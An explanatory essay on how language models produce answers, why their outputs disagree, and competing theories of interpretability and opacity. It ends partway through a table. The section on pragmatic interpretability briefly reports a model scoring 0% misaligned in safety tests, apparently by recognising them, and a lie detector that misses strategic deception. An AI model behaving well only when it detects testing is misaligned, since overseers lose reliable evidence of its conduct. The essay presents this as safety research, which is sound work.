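# What interpretability means and whether model opacity explains inconsistent outputs

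## How a language model answers, and the ways its answers can disagree

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models, mostly through chat products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write code and draft documents. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, and for language models it is low. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers a model uses to compute its answers, and nobody can tell why it gave an answer just by looking at those numbers. This is why people call language models "black boxes". The same models also give different, sometimes contradictory, answers to essentially the same question, and many people blame the contradictions on this opacity. Whether they are right depends on how a model gets from a question to an answer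 and on the kind of disagreement.

### From text to scores

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would follow the text so far. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that repeating this step twenty times with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations.

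The model computes the scores from two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are set during training and stay the same for every user and every question until the developer changes the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a new prompt changes only the context and the activations.

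Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads do part of this by bringing in information from earlier tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the last word could refer to the chicken or the road. When processing "it", a head might give a high weight to both words and add what the network has computed about them to the numbers for "it". Each layer has several heads, each with its own weights, so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

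The rest comes from the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common picture of this layer as a kind of memory. One set of weights responds to patterns in the running list, and for each pattern found, a second set adds a stored list of numbers.

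After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list of activations into scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal give a small example in which a customer-service system receives the words "refund order please". Its toy vocabulary has four tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The final list of activations has two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and the weights for looking up the order are (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant added in one case, gives the other three actions logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

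Every attention head and every MLP layer adds its output to the running list, so the final logit is a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the input token. A researcher with access to the internals can therefore measure how much a given head raised or lowered a given token's score. The terms are not independent, though, because later components work from what earlier ones have added.

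### From scores to a token

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A low temperature exaggerates the gaps between logits and a high one flattens them. For the refund request, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities from the same four logits:

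| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software still has to pick a token. With sampling, it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the refund system would do something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs, even though the request and the network stayed the same. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. People also call this "temperature 0", although the formula would divide by zero there, so software treats the setting as a request for greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems sample. Greedy decoding should in theory give the same output every time, but Thinking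 Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how arithmetic and server load can still make it vary.

Under controlled conditions, a language model computes the same logits every time it is given the same input. Chance enters only afterwards, when the software draws a token, so it is imprecise to call the model itself random. Even the draw is repeatable if the software starts its random-number generator from the same seed.

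The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so early choices affect later ones. Once a reply has begun with "Yes", the model scores every later token as a continuation of that opening. If "Yes" was the wrong answer and was picked by chance, the rest of the reply can end up defending it.

### Five ways for answers to disagree

Inconsistency is disagreement between outputs that ought to agree, whether or not any of them is correct. Someone who asks for a slogan ten times probably wants ten different slogans, so those outputs need not agree. Researchers have not settled which outputs ought to. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found that there was no common definition and that some definitions contradict each other. This section distinguishes five cases, using an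 imaginary chatbot that gives housing advice as the example.

The simplest kind of disagreement occurs when a model gives different answers to the same prompt. A tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit because the paint has faded?" and gets a no. She pastes in the same words a minute later and gets a yes. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, call this randomness inconsistency and attribute it to sampling. However, the tenant cannot be sure that the model received the same input both times. Chat systems put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words without showing it to the user. Jurafsky and Martin mention one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that ran to 1,700 words. Some systems also add retrieved documents or notes from earlier conversations. Any of this added text could have changed between her two questions.

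Answers can also change when the same question is worded differently or asked in another context. The tenant is told no, while her landlord, who asks "May I make a deduction for faded paint?", is told yes. This can happen without any randomness. Suppose that rewording the refund request moved the activations in the toy example from (1.0, 0.5) to (−0.2, 1.5). With the same weights, asking for clarification would score 1.4 and looking up the order 1.1, so greedy decoding would switch from looking up the order to asking for clarification.

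Sometimes the questions are different, but their answers are logically linked. The tenant asks whether her notice period is longer than 30 days, then whether it is 30 days or shorter, and the chatbot answers yes both times. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, defines logical consistency as a model not contradicting itself, its knowledge base or the rules of logic across different questions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, cite a real case in which a model answered yes when asked whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another, *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes again when asked the reverse. A check that only looked for identical answers would miss this contradiction, because both answers are yes. Ahn and Yin found a related failure when they asked models which answers in a list were correct and then which were incorrect. The two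 replies often conflicted.

A single reply can contradict itself. For example, a chatbot might say that fading is ordinary wear and that landlords must bear the cost of ordinary wear, then conclude that the landlord may keep the deposit. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model's reasoning on a maths problem reaches 70, but its final answer is 777. They also test whether the opinion a model states in one conversation matches the action it chooses when prompted to act in another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) warns that when companies use models to grade other outputs, a model that does not flag contradictions between reasons and conclusions can approve flawed explanations in bulk.

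Finally, the same prompt can give different answers before and after a model update. The tenant's question always gets a no in May, then always gets a yes in June, after the developer has replaced the model. The answers come from two different models, because the weights have changed, but the tenant sees one product under one name. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the sources of variation that a fixed random seed usually cannot remove in a hosted service.

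### Counting agreement

A model can be steady in one of these respects and erratic in another, as *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* notes, so a consistency score means little until one knows what the testers varied. One also needs to know how they counted. The usual measure is pairwise agreement: take every possible pair of outputs and find the share of pairs that agree. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate software requirements into logical formulas, five times each, and scored the repeats with this formula:

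C = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of runs and n_k is the number of runs that gave answer k. Suppose that seven of ten runs give A and three give B. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 24 agree (21 pairs of As and 3 pairs of Bs), or 53%. This percentage estimates the chance that two people who each ask the question once will get the same answer.

Other researchers count differently. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the share of runs that gave the commonest answer, which for the same ten runs is 70%. Two papers could thus report "53% consistent" and "70% consistent" about identical behaviour. The gap varies with how the answers split:

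| Split of ten runs | Pairwise agreement | Share of commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9–1 | 80% | 90% |
| 7–3 | 53% | 70% |
| 7–1–1–1 | 47% | 70% |
| 5–5 | 44% | 50% |

Unlike the simpler share, pairwise agreement reflects whether the minority answers agree with each other. It is also less harsh than it can look, because ten runs on a yes-or-no question can't score below 44%, which is the score for an even split.

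Both measures depend on a decision about when two outputs count as the same. Multiple-choice answers match if they give the same letter. Free text needs a rule, such as counting two replies as equivalent if each implies the other. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't.

### Consistent and wrong

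Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that repeating a question does not expose. They put each question to a model once with greedy decoding and fifteen times at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all sixteen replies meant the same thing. They tested Alibaba's Qwen models, from 3 to 72 billion weights, and Meta's Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between runs became much rarer, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current ones. Self-consistent errors also largely differed from model to model. The largest Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one mid-sized Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

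A model can also be consistent without being accurate. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran open models from 2024 five times on the same exam questions, changing only the random seed. The smallest, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, had low accuracy but a pairwise agreement of 92.5% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. A Llama model of about the same size had a pairwise agreement of only 54.4%, yet its overall accuracy moved by just 2.3 points between runs because the changes in its individual answers roughly cancelled out.

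When a question has a single right answer, disagreement between runs limits accuracy, because at most seven runs in a 7–3 split can be right. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since every run can give the same wrong answer. Nalbandyan and colleagues say that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its mistakes is arguably preferable. That seems right for a developer with an answer key, who can find a stable mistake and fix it. It is probably worse for the tenant, because her only check is to ask again, which won't reveal a mistake the model repeats.

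She can infer from a low agreement score that something is wrong, but not why, and this is where people blame the model for being a black box. The term is harmless when Jurafsky and Martin treat the network as a black box for a whole chapter so that they can explain text generation before transformers. But someone who says that a model contradicts itself "because it is a black box" is making a claim about causes. What would have to be true for that claim to hold?

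## Competing accounts of what it is to interpret a model

Calling a model a black box implies that people could have interpreted it. Researchers disagree about what interpreting a model requires, and even about whether interpretability is a property of the model or something people do with it.

A hypothetical failure makes their answers easier to compare. A model correctly answers 1879 when asked, "In what year was Albert Einstein born?", but writes that he was born in 1897 when asked for a short biography of him. It uses greedy decoding and makes the same mistake every time, so random sampling doesn't explain the error. What would count as interpreting this failure?

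### Transparency and after-the-fact explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some meant transparency, or understanding how a model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, or information extracted from a finished model, which may reveal little about how it works.

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person given the input and the weights can, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A step in a decision tree, for example, might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that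 it always arrives at the same solution.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training it provably leads to a single solution, but with enough inputs nobody could grasp the whole model at once, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network might then be easier to follow. Even readable weights can mislead, because a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Researchers still sort models by these properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's three notions and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

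Language models do badly on all three. One with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications to produce a single token. At one per second, a person would need about 250 years to compute the first token of Einstein's biography, and would then know which token the model produces but probably not why. Researchers can split a logit into contributions from attention heads and MLP layers, but almost no single weight has a meaning that anyone could put into words. As for training, Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem. By these standards, nobody has interpreted either the wrong birth year or the right one, since the same weights produced both.

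Post-hoc explanation is less demanding. People can prompt the model to explain its output, look up similar examples from its training, or draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton remarks that if human beings are interpretable at all, it is in this way, because they explain their decisions in words without revealing how their brains reached them. The danger is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. The Einstein model might generate the explanation that it accidentally swapped two digits, which may have nothing to do with what happened. People also give misleading explanations. Lipton mentions college admissions officials who attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguises discrimination.

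In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They propose to distinguish good explanations from merely pleasing ones by measuring what people can do with them. The most convincing and most expensive test is to have experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. A less expensive test gives lay people a simplified task. Researchers can also test without people by measuring something like the number of rules in a model, provided that earlier experiments have shown that this measure tracks human understanding.

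Two of the simplified tasks suit the Einstein case. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and a new input and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. Suppose someone explains the failure by saying that the model garbles dates when it has to fit them into flowing prose. Testers could give volunteers this explanation and ask them which year the model will print in a biography of Marie Curie, or how to reword the Einstein request so that the model gives 1879. If the volunteers do no better than people who never saw the explanation, it has failed the test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) applied the same idea to mathematical formulas. Its survey tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability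 with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range.

A person can pass such a test without knowing anything about the model's internals. Someone who had read a thousand of the biographies it wrote might predict its errors very well. Doshi-Velez and Kim would not mind, because they want a measure that works for any kind of explanation, whether it is the model itself or something produced afterwards. They also doubt that every system needs explaining. In their view, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, for instance because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. They see no such need for sorting post by postcode or for avoiding aircraft collisions, which engineers have studied thoroughly.

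### Models built for interpretation

Lipton worried that strict demands for transparency would rule out any model able to match people at complex tasks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with a clear structure and meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. In her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while a readable model let the team find mistakes in the data and make better predictions.

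Rudin therefore advises building models that people can read and no longer explaining the others. She argues that an explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere, and it is wrong wherever it differs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

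A model that imitates another's predictions may not work in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race itself. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions". Saliency maps have a different flaw because they leave out too much. For one photograph of a husky, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

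The argument succeeds against a second model that stands in for the whole of the first, but not against narrower explanations. "The model printed 1897 because the request contained the word 'biography'" explains only one output, and it could be true. The 10% still matters to anyone studying inconsistency, because a stand-in that matches the model on most birth-year questions might predict 1879 for both Einstein prompts and so miss the model's contradiction.

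Rudin mainly had kinds of data other than text in mind, and a model like ChatGPT cannot be written as three rules. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to build interpretability into a language model by other means. Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs, has to express its output partly in terms of human-readable concepts that an automated process named before training.

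They first needed a list of concepts. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had another language model tag each one, which gave about 500 million tags. After merging and filtering they had some 33,000 concepts, and they trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then inserted a layer of these concepts just before the model computes its logits. The logit of a token y becomes a sum:

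ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that the model does not attribute to any concept. The contributions are exact because the model computes its output as this sum. Training penalises a large residual, because otherwise the model could rely almost entirely on the residual and barely use the concepts.

Users can also remove a word from the prompt and measure the effect. This test is doubtful in an ordinary model, which may not have been trained on text with gaps and may react to the gap itself. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so its training included gaps. Finally, it can retrieve training texts that it represents in a similar way to its output. Madsen and colleagues claim only this similarity, not that the texts caused the output.

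They set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- The variables named in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes those variables.
- Training must have prepared the model for such changes.
- The labels must describe correctly, in terms people understand, what the variables encode.
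- The labelled variables must account for at least a stated share of the output, with the rest reported openly.

These conditions are hard to meet, and a model can meet some but not others. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The label would then be misleading, even though the variable's measured contribution would still be exact.

With this model, one could read off which concepts favoured 1897 over 1879, suppress one of them and run the request again. That would count as an interpretation of the failure if the concepts explained the difference. They might not, because both years belong to the same topics and the difference between them could be largely in the residual. The breakdown would then be exact but nearly useless. It would also begin quite late in the computation. It would not explain why the lower layers activated certain concepts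 for a biography, which is still a matter of ordinary transformer arithmetic, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable.

The main practical objection is cost. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it saw no signs of such techniques becoming cheap enough for the most advanced models. Steerling-8B partly answers this objection, because its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The concept layer holds 4% of its weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that the share would fall below 1% in the largest models. In series of smaller models that they trained over a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed small and fixed, and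 the models' internal representations matched human concepts better as computing power grew. Steerling-8B is still far smaller than the largest models, so the case for using the method in them rests on extrapolation.

### Rewriting explanations that people cannot follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that an ordinary neural network has a proper explanation, which Rudin and Madsen and colleagues both assume it lacks. That 1897 gets the highest score can be deduced from the weights, the prompt and the rules of arithmetic. Philosophers of science have counted deductions of this general form as explanations since the 1940s. This one has billions of steps, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation, even if its length stops people from understanding it.

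On their account, one interprets an explanation to get another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old one. The table applies their distinctions to the Einstein case.

| Type of interpretation | How the new explanation relates to the old | Einstein example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | It explains the same fact in a different way | Why this token scored highest, in terms of a few attention heads and no longer every weight |
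| Total | It changes everything, including the description of the fact | Why "the model got the birth year wrong", with plain words in place of token numbers and activations |
| Local | It covers only some of the outputs that the old one covered | Why the year is wrong in this biography, with no claim about other prompts |
| Global | It keeps the full range | How the model produces birth years in general |
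| Approximate | It gives similar outputs by a simpler rule | A small decision tree that predicts most of the model's birth years |
| Isomorphic | It has the same structure in a more familiar form | A readable program equivalent to the network |

Making an explanation local can simplify it without any loss of accuracy. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |x|. For positive inputs, "it returns x" is simpler and still correct. Approximating a network f with a simpler function g does lose accuracy, which can be measured by averaging or adding up the squared differences (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs. A decision tree can approximate a network arbitrarily closely, but the trees that imitate useful networks well tend to be so large that they are no easier to understand.

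This bears on Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the original model redundant. A person can understand only one of two equivalent descriptions, just as someone may understand an English sentence but not its translation. A perfect copy of a model in a familiar form would therefore be useful. Rudin could reply that one should then use the copy and retire the original. She would have a point where such a copy exists, but nobody has one for a large language model.

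If this account is right, people can keep complex models and still understand them, though different people will need different explanations. An explanation of the wrong birth year may satisfy an engineer but be useless to the person who wanted the biography. The obvious weakness is that calling a network "explained" because its arithmetic is available doesn't help anyone who asks why it wrote 1897. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and say that such a person is really asking for understanding. They also concede that judging whether an interpretation has succeeded requires first deciding what makes an explanation understandable, which they leave to others. Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tasks could fill that gap. If people predict the model's birth years better with the new explanation than with the old one, the interpretation has succeeded for them.

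### Explaining the mechanism

Some of the best-known research on the internals of language models is called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps. Researchers at Anthropic, where he and others moved, later compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. By 2024 people were using the term so loosely that Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, counted four meanings. The narrow technical meaning is finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for any work from one community, which grew up around AI safety, and others use it for interpretability research in general.

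The two technical senses set very different standards for explaining the Einstein failure. Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that attends to the word "born" when the model answers the direct question but to another word when it writes the biography. That finding counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it is only a hint, because the head's behaviour might not affect the year the model gives. The researcher would have to intervene, for example by switching the head off, and see whether the year changed.

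Some researchers set a stricter test, which requires an explanation to trace the complete causal path from the prompt to the output. Few others have adopted it, and most early mechanistic work would fail it. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate this with one of the field's best-known findings, the induction head. This is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated patterns. Given the text "ABABA", some heads look for an earlier A, and others attend to the token after it, B. This account doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how attending to B leads it to predict B.

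Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The definition is meant to separate it from other kinds of interpretability. Model-level explanations are about the network itself. For example, a model-level explanation of a diagnosis describes what the network did to arrive at it, rather than why the diagnosis makes sense medically.

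The term "ontic" comes from the philosophy of science. On the ontic view, as Erasmus and colleagues describe it, an explanation is part of the world, like the mechanism it concerns, and exists whether or not anyone describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly think that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers have to extract. This explanation consists of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent. A causal-mechanistic explanation shows how the parts of the network and their activities produce the output. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, if one attention head carries the wrong year into Einstein's biography, switching it off should change the output. An unchanged output would be evidence against that explanation.

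They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well, meaning that the activations s_i it predicts at each layer i are close to the activations x_i that the model computes. The rule "print 1879 for a direct question and 1897 for a biography" reproduces both Einstein answers, so it is behaviourally faithful to them. It predicts no activations, so it has no explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has just one ideal explanation of this kind, though whether experiments can identify it is a separate question.

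Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that when networks learn to generalise, they learn algorithms that people can understand. They present it as a conjecture. The argument for it is that a network can only generalise by picking up regularities in the world, and regularities make a short explanation possible. But a short explanation isn't necessarily understandable. A zip file, in their example, is more compact than the original and no clearer. Madsen and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary networks. They say that training rewards good predictions but doesn't reward internal structure that makes sense to people.

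Einstein's birth year is an awkward case for the optimists because it does not follow from any general rule, so a model has to memorise it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Their principle covers only algorithms that generalise, so it does not guarantee an intelligible reason why the model recalls the year in one setting and not in another, though there may well be one.

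### Judging interpretations by their use

The DeepMind team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but announced in a December 2025 post that it had changed its aim. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards complete reverse-engineering. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features in the hope that people can understand each one. The researchers kept reducing the error in these breakdowns, but could not say how much a reduction mattered while some error remained. They learned more by trying the tools on practical tasks. For instance, they found that a classifier built from such features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better, as they had expected it to.

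Google DeepMind now recommends starting from a real goal, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. While the model was running, researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders. This repaired the safety test even though the researchers understood very little of what else was going on in the model.

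Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn this attitude into a standard for the field. Interpretability work is actionable, they say, if it produces insights about a model that guide decisions which serve a purpose outside interpretability research and which people would not have made otherwise. They grade such work on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers say what to do, and on validation, which is how well the researchers have shown that doing it helps. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained of too little actionability.

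For the Einstein failure, "our findings could help to make models more factual" would score low on both scales. If researchers discovered that the model recalls dates reliably only near the start of a reply, "have the model list all dates before it writes the biography" would be a concrete but untested recommendation. To score high on validation as well, they would have to try it on many biographies and show that birth years become more accurate while the rest of the text gets no worse. They would also have to compare it with simple alternatives such as fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Orgad and colleagues stress this comparison because, in a 2025 benchmark, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

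Many researchers object that science does not work this way. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental work. The computer scientist David Bau similarly argues for curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree with him that exploratory research is necessary and do not demand that every paper have an application, but they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible.

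A second worry is that proxy tasks can drift from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind post, warns that this becomes more likely the harder people optimise the proxy. The DeepMind team makes the same point with the example of a lie detector that only catches models that openly write that they should lie. It would do very well on a badly designed benchmark but miss strategic deception. Likewise, a developer who tests only whether a model gets Einstein's birth year right could pass by putting the year in the system prompt, and the model might still get everyone else's wrong.

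### Where the accounts conflict

Some of these accounts answer different questions, so they can all be right. Lipton's kinds of transparency describe a model, while Erasmus and colleagues describe something that people do to explanations. Orgad and colleagues ask whether the result is useful. A researcher could therefore say without contradiction that the Einstein model is not simulatable, that its failure still has a local explanation, and that this explanation led to a good fix. People also want different things from an explanation. A developer needs to know what to repair, and a reader of the biography needs to know whether to trust the date.

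Other disagreements are real, such as how to classify a decision tree that reproduces the model's birth years well but reaches them by different steps. If the tree helps someone understand the model better, Erasmus and colleagues can call it an interpretation. Rudin would not call it an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would consider it unfaithful. The stricter view seems better for inconsistency, because a tree with the wrong steps may predict both Einstein answers and still lead a developer to the wrong repair.

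Researchers also disagree about whether a network already contains an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does. Erasmus and colleagues consider this kind of objective explanation irrelevant, because people who call for explainable AI want something they can understand. Madsen and colleagues think the structures people look for have to be put into the network during training. Their larger models matched human concepts better, but all their models had been trained to match them, so it is unclear what happens in ordinary models.

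The sharpest conflict is over what counts as success. Suppose a developer tries a dozen instructions at random, and one of them, "check all dates", fixes the Einstein failure and others like it, but nobody knows why. The DeepMind team would be content if it served the goal, and says it doesn't much care whether such work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues would welcome the fix but would not call it actionable interpretability, because no insight into the model led to it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, interpretation would not have begun. They would, however, be satisfied with a complete and correct account of the mechanism that nobody could use for anything, while the DeepMind team would want to know which task it helped with.

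## What opacity is, and whether it can cause inconsistency

Nobody can yet interpret a large language model by the stricter of these standards, but that doesn't show that opacity makes such models contradict themselves. Whether it could depends on what opacity is. Philosophers defined it well before ChatGPT, because computer simulations had already given scientists results that no one could check by hand.

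### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Roughly, these are the steps that bear on why one should accept the result. They can vary from person to person, since a student may need a line of a proof that an expert finds trivial. A process is essentially opaque to someone who could never know all of these steps, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many calculations for anyone to examine. Boge, working with Paul Grünke, added a further grade, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one at all could know completely.

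A full record of the calculations may not help much. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. A printout of every activation behind a chatbot's reply would be much the same.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, a lack of technical skill, and machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. The tenant with the housing chatbot probably faces all three. The company hides the system prompt, she can't read the code, and the engineers, who can read both, still can't say what most of the weights do.

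Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and lack of skill and asks what remains opaque to experts. Her answer distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows, meaning the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
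- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Someone can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Engineers know the algorithm that trained a neural network and can trace its arithmetic, but they don't know what procedure the network learned, so Creel says they lack functional transparency. They may also lack run transparency, for example if they have all the weights but don't know which other requests the server was processing at the same time.

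In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), Beisbart writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs. Beisbart treats the nature of opacity, its sources and the value of removing it as separate questions, and doesn't assume that opaque systems are bad. For example, Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing the next prediction of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its record is so good.

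### Why ignorance does not change an answer

There is a short argument that opacity cannot be what makes answers disagree:

1. Opacity is a relation between a process and an inquirer. The same chatbot can be opaque to the tenant and less opaque to the engineer who runs it.
2. Inconsistency is a fact about outputs. Once it is clear which answers ought to agree, they either do or they don't, whoever is looking.
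3. An inquirer can learn more about a process without altering it.
4. So learning more does not by itself change the outputs, and the inquirer's earlier ignorance was not what made them disagree.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a secret formula and then publishes it. The formula is no longer opaque to the applicants, but every score stays the same.

If the argument is right, opacity and inconsistency should be able to occur separately, and all four combinations do exist:

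| | Outputs agree | Outputs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A published price list | A published rule that includes a coin toss |
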